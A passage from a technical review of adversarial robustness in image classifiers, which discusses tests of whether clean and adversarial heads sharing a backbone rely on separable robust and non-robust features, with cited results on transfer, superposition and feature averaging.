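The robust units' accuracy seems implausibly high. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, keeping only these units raised clean accuracy from 43.13% to 96.35%. This is probably because the classification loss used to choose the units includes each image's true label. The procedure can keep the units that support the right answer for that image, so the choice of units passes the label on to the network. For the attacked images in the table, the procedure chose the units using the clean originals, which would explain why the attacks had so little effect.

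The same problem affects their finding that the non-robust units alone predicted the attacker's class about 92% to 95% of the time on attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled the network. If the procedure has already set aside the units that favour the true class, the remaining units will tend to favour the wrong one.

The sorting also depends on the method's settings. In some networks, the two groups' accuracies swapped when β rose above 5. A unit with no effect on the prediction would count as non-robust, because the penalty alone would set its noise to its natural variation, which cannot exceed the threshold.

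A fairer test of a two-headed network would measure each unit's average noise tolerance on one set of images, once for each head. The tester would then keep the two groups of units fixed and measure accuracy on different images. If the heads are separated, they should depend on largely different units, but heads that share units could still rely on separate directions.

### New heads on frozen backbones

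A new head on a frozen backbone can use only the features the backbone already computes. The full test freezes three backbones, one from the two-headed network and one from each of the two independent networks, and trains a new clean head and a new adversarial head on each. Published results cover the independent networks.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared vision transformers trained on ImageNet with and without attacks. They fitted new heads for CIFAR-10 and for Caltech-256, a set of photographs of objects. Robust accuracy is under PGD-10 at 8/255:

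| Backbone | New training | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Caltech-256: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, frozen | Adversarial linear head | 52.99% / 0.21% | 53.80% / 0.50% |
| Standard, not frozen | Adversarial training of all layers | 87.91% / 50.45% | 52.82% / 25.91% |
| Adversarially trained, frozen | Adversarial linear head | 84.42% / 35.81% | 79.35% / 48.22% |
| Adversarially trained, frozen | Clean linear head | 89.57% / 19.87% | 82.85% / 32.72% |

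The adversarial head had almost no robustness on the frozen standard backbone. Training all the layers produced a robust network, so the frozen features were the obstacle. Pretraining the backbone on more data did not solve the problem either, since an adversarial head on a frozen CLIP backbone had 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

These results are evidence against the idea that clean training leaves robust features in separate directions that an adversarial head can select. They do not establish that robust and non-robust features are entangled, because the standard backbone may lack robust features or hold them in a form that a linear head cannot extract. A deeper head might extract them, but this seems unlikely because Siddiqui and Breuel failed to make networks robust by retraining only late layers.

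On the adversarially trained backbone, the clean and adversarial heads had the same features available, but their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by 16 points. This setup resembles the plain two-headed network, except that neither head influenced the backbone. The clean head was more than half as robust as the adversarial head, so it evidently relied partly on robust features. The true robust accuracies are probably lower than these, since the adversarial head on a different transformer, Swin, had 37.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 but 26.6% under AutoAttack.

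Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, replaced only the final layer of adversarially trained networks and trained the new layer on clean images from the same dataset. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, clean accuracy rose from 59.25% to 67.69%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 22.85% to 8.71%. With a budget of 0.5, the changes were much smaller: clean accuracy rose from 88.34% to 88.78%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 68.30% to 67.16%. The adversarially trained backbones had evidently kept fragile information that their original classifiers made little or no use of. Carletti and colleagues suggest that a network could sort its features by robustness, which would let users switch between tasks that need different amounts of robustness.

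Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) found no such loss of robustness in an earlier paper, *Adversarially robust transfer learning*. They also retrained the last layers of robust CIFAR networks on clean images, but accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 rose slightly. It dropped suddenly only when they retrained more of the network. The two studies used different architectures, budgets and training schedules. Training length may matter because a linear layer tends to learn first from the directions in which the features vary most, which may also be the more robust ones. Testers should therefore record the new head's accuracies at several points in training.

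Fitting a new layer can hide differences between networks. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, and treat high accuracy as evidence that the networks are similar. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that this could give high accuracy even for layers at very different depths. They suspect that the connecting layer finds new features that happen to give similar results, instead of reproducing the ones the second network normally uses.

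Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter version of stitching. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's features almost match those for the original. They train the connecting layer on these artificial images, using the second network's own responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the second network relies on details that the first ignores, the artificial images lack those details, and the layer trained on them performs poorly on ordinary images. With this method, robust and non-robust ResNet-18s were less similar than in earlier stitching studies. The method could also compare two heads with private layers.

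### Training sets made from each head

The fourth test repeats Ilyas and colleagues' two experiments, using each head in turn to alter the images. For the relabelling experiment, the tester attacks one head to push every image towards the next class in the list, relabels the image as that class, and trains a new network on the results. In the original experiment, the new network learned to classify normal images only when it was trained on images altered with a standard network. A similar contrast between the clean head and the adversarial head would suggest that their perturbations carry different features.

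Using random target classes instead would make the test less reliable. Ilyas and colleagues wanted the relabelled images to have only non-robust features that predict the new label, but a small perturbation can also add a little robust information. Suppose a robust feature *f* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1 towards the assigned label *y*. With random labels, *f* and *y* start out uncorrelated, but after the attack

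$$\mathbb{E}[y(f + 0.1y)] = \mathbb{E}[yf] + 0.1 = 0.1$$

A new network could learn this weak correlation and apply it to normal images. If every cat becomes "dog" and every dog becomes "cat", *f* equals −*y* before the attack and the correlation afterwards is −0.9. The feature then cannot explain high accuracy on normal images.

Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, each a weighted sum of pixel values, and confirmed by calculation that they were robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these features. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on normal test images; the classifier reached 23.5% when the targets were random and 6.81% when the target was always the next class.

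Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for random targets on CIFAR-10, so the leaked share may be larger than this comparison implies. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because more complex robust features could leak too. When random targets are used to test a two-headed network, robust features could account for part of the new network's accuracy and make the clean head's perturbations appear to carry non-robust features.

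The other experiment makes "robustified" images by matching a network's last internal features. Two linear heads share those features, so this would produce the same images for both. The tester would have to match each head's class scores instead, or the features in that head's private layers, if it has any. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* uses robustified images as a test set, and a tester could do the same to score existing heads without training a new network.

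Robustified images still contain some non-robust features. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) notes that networks trained on them are meaningfully robust only at small perturbation budgets. The choice of attack also matters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests such networks with AutoAttack at 4/255 instead of PGD.

### Sensitivity to small changes

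Attacks look for the worst change to an image. A sensitivity test measures how strongly a head responds, on average, to every small change of a chosen kind. If *J* is the table of derivatives of the head's class scores with respect to those changes, the average over images is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]$$

For a small change along direction *v*, a head's average squared response is proportional to $v^\top G v$. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the matrices for the two heads, the directions where $v^\top (G_1 - G_2) v$ is most positive or most negative are the changes that affect one head much more than the other.

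Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, applied this method to the final internal features of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. They had ten networks with standard training and five each with PGD training, TRADES and MART, another form of adversarial training. The changes were smooth distortions that slightly bend the image, built from 32 basic patterns. They used some of the networks to find the distortions that best distinguished two training methods, then tested these on other networks and new images. The score measured how much more one set of distortions than the other reduced the network's margin for the correct class. The table gives the average difference in this score between the two groups of networks:

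| Training methods compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Standard and PGD | 0.99 |
| Standard and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Standard and MART | 1.14 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |
| TRADES and MART | 0.22 |
| PGD and MART | −0.01 |

Standard networks thus differed much more from robust networks than robust networks did from each other. In all three comparisons with standard networks, the chosen distortions worked better than random distortions, distortions to which both groups were sensitive, and distortions found after shuffling the group labels. The statistical evidence is weaker than the ten repeated splits suggest, because every split drew on the same five networks for each robust method. The differences also appeared in earlier layers.

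These were separate networks, and smooth distortions are unlike adversarial perturbations, so the study does not show that robust and non-robust features separate within one backbone. For two linear heads, the test would have to use the class scores, because both heads receive the same final internal features. It would also help to divide each *G* by the sum of its diagonal entries, as Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani do in a variant of their method. Otherwise a head could stand out just because it responds more strongly to everything.

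Differences in weighting alone can produce large differences in sensitivity. In the worked example, $x_1$ accounts for 50% of the total squared sensitivity of $x_1 + 10m$ and 99% of that of $x_1 + m$, although both sums use both features. A set of changes that strongly affects one head and barely affects the other would be stronger evidence of separation.

### Visualisations

The last test starts from noise or a photograph and adjusts the image to raise one head's score for a class. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) illustrates how robust networks usually differ from standard ones. They produce recognisable images without extra constraints, and matching the internal features they compute for an image approximately recovers that image.

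This is the weakest of the six tests. Images generated from a clean head may look like noise even if the head also uses visible shapes, as with Wang and colleagues' non-robust encoder. The constraints also affect how the images look. Kim, Lee and Ro produced recognisable images from units they had classed as non-robust, but their method included techniques that favour natural-looking images. The test should at least use the same constraints, starting images and number of steps for both heads.

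The backbone may affect plots of pixel importance more than the head does. Hua and colleagues plotted which pixels most affected the loss after adversarial training for Caltech-256. The plots showed clearer object structure with a robust backbone than with a standard one, unless they had retrained the whole standard network. Two linear heads on one backbone might therefore produce similar plots even if one head is much more robust than the other.

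### Reading an attack matrix

The figures below are invented accuracies at a budget of 8/255 for a two-headed network with an extra clean head and for a pair of independent networks. In the last two columns, the attacks target the independent networks themselves.

| Attack made against | Clean head | Second clean head | Adversarial head | Independent clean network | Independent adversarial network |
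|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 94% | 83% | 95% | 85% |
| Nothing, with random noise added | 91% | 91% | 82% | 92% | 84% |
| Clean head or network | 0% | 2% | 74% | 0% | 83% |
| Second clean head | 2% | 0% | 74% | – | – |
| Adversarial head or network | 35% | 35% | 48% | 65% | 50% |

The transfer results can be read as evidence that the heads rely on different features. An attack on the clean head lowers the adversarial head's accuracy by only 9 points, while a direct attack lowers it by 35. The attack on the clean head also fools the second clean head almost completely, so it does transfer between heads that use the same features. The clean head's accuracy falls to 35% under an attack on the adversarial head, which is compatible with separation because a clean head can use robust features as well as non-robust ones.

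A supporter of entanglement would point out that attacks transfer more strongly between the two heads than between the independent networks. Attacking the independent clean network lowers the adversarial network's accuracy by only 2 points, hardly more than random noise does. The adversarial head loses more when the clean head is attacked, which suggests that sharing a backbone has made it depend on some of the clean head's fragile features, with a smaller weight. In the other direction, attacks on the adversarial head leave the clean head with 35% accuracy, compared with 65% for the independent clean network.

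Both readings fit the matrix, so choosing between them would require the removal test. The tester deletes the directions along which the attack on the clean head moves the features furthest, then attacks the adversarial head again. Under separation, the adversarial head's predictions should stay almost the same, with accuracies near 83% and 48%. Under entanglement, they should change, but not necessarily for the worse, since deleting *m* in the worked example made sign($x_1 + m$) more robust.

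## Evidence on whether the features can be separated at all

No arrangement of heads can separate robust and non-robust features that are entangled in the images or the backbone. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary single-output classifiers. Some of it concerns whether images contain non-robust features that a clean head could use without robust ones, and the rest concerns whether the two kinds stay distinct once a network has learned them.

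### Non-robust features on their own

The case for separation rests mainly on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned to classify normal images by training on adversarially perturbed images relabelled as the class the perturbation targeted. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Their network classified 62.0% of normal test images correctly when the targets were random and 33.4% when the target was always the next class in the list. The original results were 63.3% and 43.7%.

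The result seems to depend on details such as the attack's settings, since the next-class figure is lower. But that figure is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, and leaked robust features cannot explain it.

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tried the random-target version on five medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound images. For each dataset, they trained a WideResNet-16-8, attacked the training images with 100 PGD steps at 4/255, relabelled them and trained a second network on them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

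In all five datasets, the second network did much better than guessing on normal test images. It reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on the X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Random targets can leak some robust information, so the tissue-slide figure may overstate what fragile features achieve alone. The X-ray result is stronger evidence because that dataset has only two classes, so a wrong label is always the opposite one. Mouton and colleagues write that a specialist would see the altered images as mislabelled. Robust features would therefore have pushed accuracy below 50%.

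Robust networks trained in the same study scored between 57% and 74% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Giving up non-robust features lowered their accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. On the tissue slides, clean accuracy was 88.55% with all features, 76.08% for the robust network and 59.24% with non-robust features alone. A clean head restricted to non-robust features would therefore classify these slides poorly.

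The networks' ranking changed when Mouton and colleagues added noise, blur and other common corruptions. On corrupted tissue slides, the robust network scored 45.78% and the standard one 24.89%. Most networks trained only on non-robust features fell almost to chance. The adversarial head of a two-headed network might therefore be the better choice for degraded scans, even without an attack. However, these were artificial corruptions of 32-by-32-pixel images, and scans from another hospital may differ in other ways.

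Both studies give good evidence that a clean head would have fragile features to use. But like the original experiments, they did not separate fragile from robust features within one network, so they do not show whether this can be done.

### Adversarial examples without features

A clean head could also be fragile without using such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky, and a new network could learn from that. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten other networks $f_i$ on the same task and minimised

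$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

The first term pushes the attacked network *f* towards the wrong class. The second keeps the other networks on the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these images, using ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Trained on the relabelled images: predicts the true class | Trained on the relabelled images: predicts the next class |
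|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack succeeded on its target almost every time, but the images rarely fooled another network. A network trained on them learned almost nothing except to give the visible objects their shifted labels. Crawford and colleagues also repeated this test and got 7.8% accuracy on the true classes, slightly below chance.

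Nakkiran also built a dataset that seems to have no fragile features. Each image is entirely black or white, with a little noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple rule resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 that fitted 99.9% of the training labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility probably came from memorising the wrong labels.

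In a reply published with the comment, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist. They wrote that they had only ever claimed that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that if some do, fixing the bugs will not make a network robust. They also saw support for their account in Nakkiran's results. If attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features, then a new network should learn nothing from attacks that do not transfer, and it learned nothing from Nakkiran's.

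Another part of the reply is less well supported. Nakkiran suggested that ordinary PGD examples might leak features only slightly. Ilyas and colleagues answered that a network trained on next-class images would then rely mostly on the visible objects, whereas theirs did better on the true classes. Nakkiran's PGD results show the same pattern for the ℓ2 attack (33.2% against 27.3%) but the reverse for the ℓ∞ attack (23.7% against 40.4%).

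How often do ordinary attacks exploit bugs? Crawford and colleagues ran targeted PGD attacks with 100 steps and checked whether each successful one also changed the average prediction of four networks trained in the same way from other random seeds. They compared the change with the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. The table counts an attack as a probable bug if the change was less than a tenth of that difference:

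| Budget | Probable bugs, standard network | Probable bugs, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the standard network changed a feature that its sister networks also relied on, but more than a third of successful attacks on the robust network did not. If heads behave like whole networks, a clean head's failures at this budget come mostly from shared features, while many of an adversarial head's remaining failures are specific to that head. The proportions would change with the attack, since Nakkiran's method finds bugs at 8/255 almost every time.

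Bugs therefore don't rule out separating the features, but they make the evidence for separation harder to interpret at small budgets. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, can reduce them. In Crawford and colleagues' standard network, it cut the share of probable bugs at a budget of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average ℓ∞ change needed to alter features that the sister networks shared stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. If a clean head were trained this way, a larger share of its fragility might come from non-robust features.

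### Features that only some training methods use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* raises a different concern, that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. The study used networks trained on class labels to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained new encoders on each version with four methods. One method used labels, and the other three were self-supervised, learning from the images alone by matching altered copies of an image, filling in missing patches or removing noise. The study used a linear classifier on top of each encoder to measure how useful its features were, as a fraction of what the same method achieved with the original images.

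The lowest of the four fractions was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

The design of the test may partly explain the low score. Each image in the non-robust dataset looks like one object but carries a faint perturbation that predicts another class. Training without labels does little to favor the perturbation over the visible object, even if the perturbation is highly predictive. The comparison suggests that the features depend on the training objective, but it doesn't settle whether they are "real".

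An ordinary two-headed network trains both heads with labels, so this finding does not settle whether such a network can separate the features. It matters more for heads attached to a frozen, self-supervised backbone, which may lack the non-robust features that a clean head would have learned if trained together with the whole network. The study found that self-supervised encoders have non-robust features of their own, but these do not transfer well either.

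### Fragile parts of robust patterns

Even if a clean head uses non-robust features, they might respond to the same things in the image as the adversarial head's features do. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon distinguished two possibilities. A non-robust feature can stand alone, responding to a statistical quirk of the dataset that is unrelated to the visible object. It can also be what they call entangled, responding to a small part of a larger robust pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose.

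Their test combined Ilyas and colleagues' two methods. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images and tested them on images robustified with an adversarially trained network. If all non-robust features existed independently of robust ones, the robustified images should not contain them, and the networks' accuracy should be no better than chance.

The table gives the range of results for robustified images from four robust networks, trained at ℓ2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. ImageNet-9 is a reduced version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on ImageNet-9.

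| Dataset and relabelling | Normal test images | Robustified test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed targets | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed targets | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

The fixed-target rows matter most because leaked robust features cannot explain them. On CIFAR-10, the margin over chance is only one to four points, and the network had not learned much. The ImageNet-9 margin of about 11 to 13 points is better evidence for entanglement.

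It is hard to say how much of the non-robust information is entangled. On robustified ImageNet-9 images, the fixed-target network kept between two-fifths and half of its advantage over guessing. Some of the lost advantage may have come from features that stand alone, but robustified images are also distorted, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 47.2% and 76.3% on them. The accuracy that remained could also come from fragile information that a robust network's last layer holds but its own classifier uses little. Carletti and colleagues' retraining experiment suggested that the last layer can hold such information, and robustifying an image would copy it too.

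Crawford and colleagues found further support for entanglement when they trained a standard network on robustified CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Bugs accounted for under 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255. When they used this network to robustify images again, the results looked like the random starting images, as they do with a standard network. Through ordinary training, the network had apparently learned fragile features from images designed to contain only robust ones. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made of useful non-robust ones.

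Entanglement limits how well the features can be separated but doesn't rule out separation. A backbone could represent the texture of a dog's nose in one direction and the dog's outline in another, with each head using a different direction, even though the image itself can't be split into two independent parts.

### What transfers from slightly robust networks

If robust and non-robust networks respond to the same patterns, attacks on one should affect the other. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with ImageNet ResNet-50s adversarially trained at different ℓ2 budgets. They attacked each one to produce a chosen wrong class, with changes of up to 16/255, and counted how often other networks then predicted that class:

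| Network that receives the images | Attack on a standard ResNet-50 | Attack on one trained at 0.1 | Attack on one trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks designed on slightly robust networks fooled other networks, none of which had adversarial training, far more often than attacks designed on a standard network did. Even CLIP, which learned from captions, was vulnerable. Evidently, some of the features that attacks exploit carry over between training methods.

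In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues changed images so that a ResNet-50's last-layer features resembled those of a target image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two images' features in other networks. In ResNet-50 V2, the average similarity was 0.28 when the original ResNet-50 was standard, about 0.50 when it had been adversarially trained at budgets from 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.32 at a budget of 5. They conclude that slightly robust networks share many features with every standard network, while two standard networks may share few. They suggest that training at larger budgets stops a network from using many of the features that standard networks use.

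A very robust network's features are harder to change, so part of the decline at large budgets may simply have occurred because the changed images matched the target less closely from the start.

These results suggest that the training budget affects how well two heads can separate the features. An adversarial head trained at a small budget would probably share many features with the clean head. A larger budget might reduce the overlap but lower the adversarial head's clean accuracy. The experiments, which compared separate networks, suggest that separation would be limited at small budgets and don't settle whether it is possible at large ones.

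### Superposition

Features can also become tangled inside the network. A layer with *n* units has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer stores more than *n* features by using directions that overlap.

Take a backbone with two units. A robust feature *r* has the direction (1, 0) and a non-robust feature *n* has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Each direction has length 1, and their overlap, or dot product, is 0.6. The backbone passes on

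$$r\,(1,\,0) + n\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (r + 0.6n,\; 0.8n)$$

An adversarial head connected to the first unit receives *r* + 0.6*n*, which equals 1 on a clean image with *r* = 1 and *n* = 0. If an attacker lowers *n* to −2, the value falls to −0.2, so its sign flips even though *r* has not changed.

The head can still separate two features whose directions overlap. If it subtracts 0.75 times the second unit from the first, *n* cancels and the head outputs exactly *r*. But if the backbone also stores a third feature, *q*, in the direction (0.6, −0.8), the same subtraction gives *r* + 1.2*q*, which contains twice as much *q* as the first unit alone. No pair of weights on the two units cancels both *n* and *q* while keeping *r*.

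Networks can tolerate overlap between features because most features are absent from most images, so they seldom interfere with one another. But an attacker can change many features at once. If 50 features each overlap with feature *r* by 0.1 and the attacker lowers each by 0.2, the network's reading of *r* drops by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that this interference is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, and perhaps the main one. They trained small compression networks like those in Elimadi's later study. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per unit and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features they stored.

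Gorton and Lewis also studied ImageNet ResNet-18s with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features in a long list. Reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. After the third block, attacked images activated two to four times as many features as clean ones. Both measurements are indirect. A robust network's activations might be easier to rebuild only because they vary in fewer directions, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to alter superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

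Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack should succeed. For a linear network whose columns $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the directions of its input features, the best ℓ2 attack from class *j* to class *k* changes feature *i* in proportion to

$$\mathbf{v}_i^\top(\mathbf{v}_k - \mathbf{v}_j)$$

An attack should therefore alter a feature unrelated to either class if that feature's direction overlaps with theirs. In small networks, the changes that PGD found matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many units as classes, it gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

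They then forced the ten classes of CIFAR-10 through a narrow layer at the end of a vision transformer. Narrower layers made the transformer less robust relative to its clean accuracy, but clean accuracy also fell, from 81% with ten units to 54% with two, so narrowing the layer changed more than the overlap. They found that a network for modular addition was vulnerable even though its features were at right angles. Superposition is therefore enough to cause vulnerability in simple networks, but vulnerability can arise without it.

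Neither study tested two-headed networks. The clean loss rewards the backbone for storing fragile features, and the theory predicts that if these overlap with the robust features, the adversarial head becomes easier to attack, even if it puts no weight on the fragile ones. The harm should shrink as the backbone gets wider. One could check this by training two-headed networks of several widths and comparing each adversarial head with an adversarially trained network of the same width.

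The backbone might instead drop the fragile features, as Elimadi's small networks did when half of the loss was adversarial. The features they dropped interfered more with other features, and those they kept tended to lie in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Elimadi tested only four sparsity levels, chosen from the range where adversarial training consistently removed more features than standard training, so the effect may be less consistent at other levels.

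Superposition makes the features harder to separate. It also complicates the removal test, because deleting one feature's direction can disturb the features that overlap with it.

### Feature averaging

A fragile feature may consist entirely of robust ones. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied data that form *k* clusters in *d* dimensions, with mutually perpendicular centres of length √*d*. Some clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class, just as an "animal" class might contain separate clusters for cats, dogs and birds.

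A robust network would use a separate unit for each cluster. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network instead makes each unit learn roughly the average of all the cluster centres in its class, positive or negative. This classifies clean data almost perfectly, but it lets an attacker push against all the centres at once. Moving an input a distance δ lowers the response by δ√*d* for a unit that has learned a single centre, and by δ√(*pd*) for one that has learned the sum of *p* centres. An input from one cluster gives a response of *d* in both cases, so the attacker can cancel it at a distance of √*d* for the single centre but only √(*d*/*p*) for the sum, which is a fifth of the distance when a class has 25 clusters.

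Here each cluster's feature is robust, but averaging the features makes the result fragile. This differs from the earlier worked example, where each weak feature was fragile before the network combined them.

The averaging happens in the network's first layer. If that layer belongs to a backbone trained only on clean images, the backbone passes on little more than one number per class, and no adversarial head can recover the individual clusters. In this setting, the theory therefore rules out a robust head on a frozen, clean-trained backbone. This fits the results of Hua and colleagues, whose adversarial head had almost no robustness on such a backbone.

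Suppose instead that adversarial training leads the backbone to keep the clusters apart. A clean head could still average them, while the adversarial head used each one individually. The heads would then compute different functions and differ in robustness, but there would be no non-robust information to delete, and removing any cluster's direction would harm both heads. The hybrid filters in Rebuffi and colleagues' co-trained network may also be shared features of this kind.

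Finer labels can prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues proved that a network trained to predict an input's cluster, with the cluster probabilities then summed into two classes, learns the clusters separately and is about as robust as the data allow. They also tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes split into two groups of five. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust to larger ℓ2 PGD attacks than networks trained only on the two group labels.

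The theorem assumes perpendicular clusters, a two-layer network with a fixed second layer, and a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real images, and the CIFAR-10 comparison did not use AutoAttack. Finer labels also don't guarantee robustness, because Li and colleagues constructed a network that classifies every cluster correctly but is not robust. Still, someone with detailed labels, such as dog breeds, could train the shared layers on them before attaching the two heads, then test whether the adversarial head becomes more robust.
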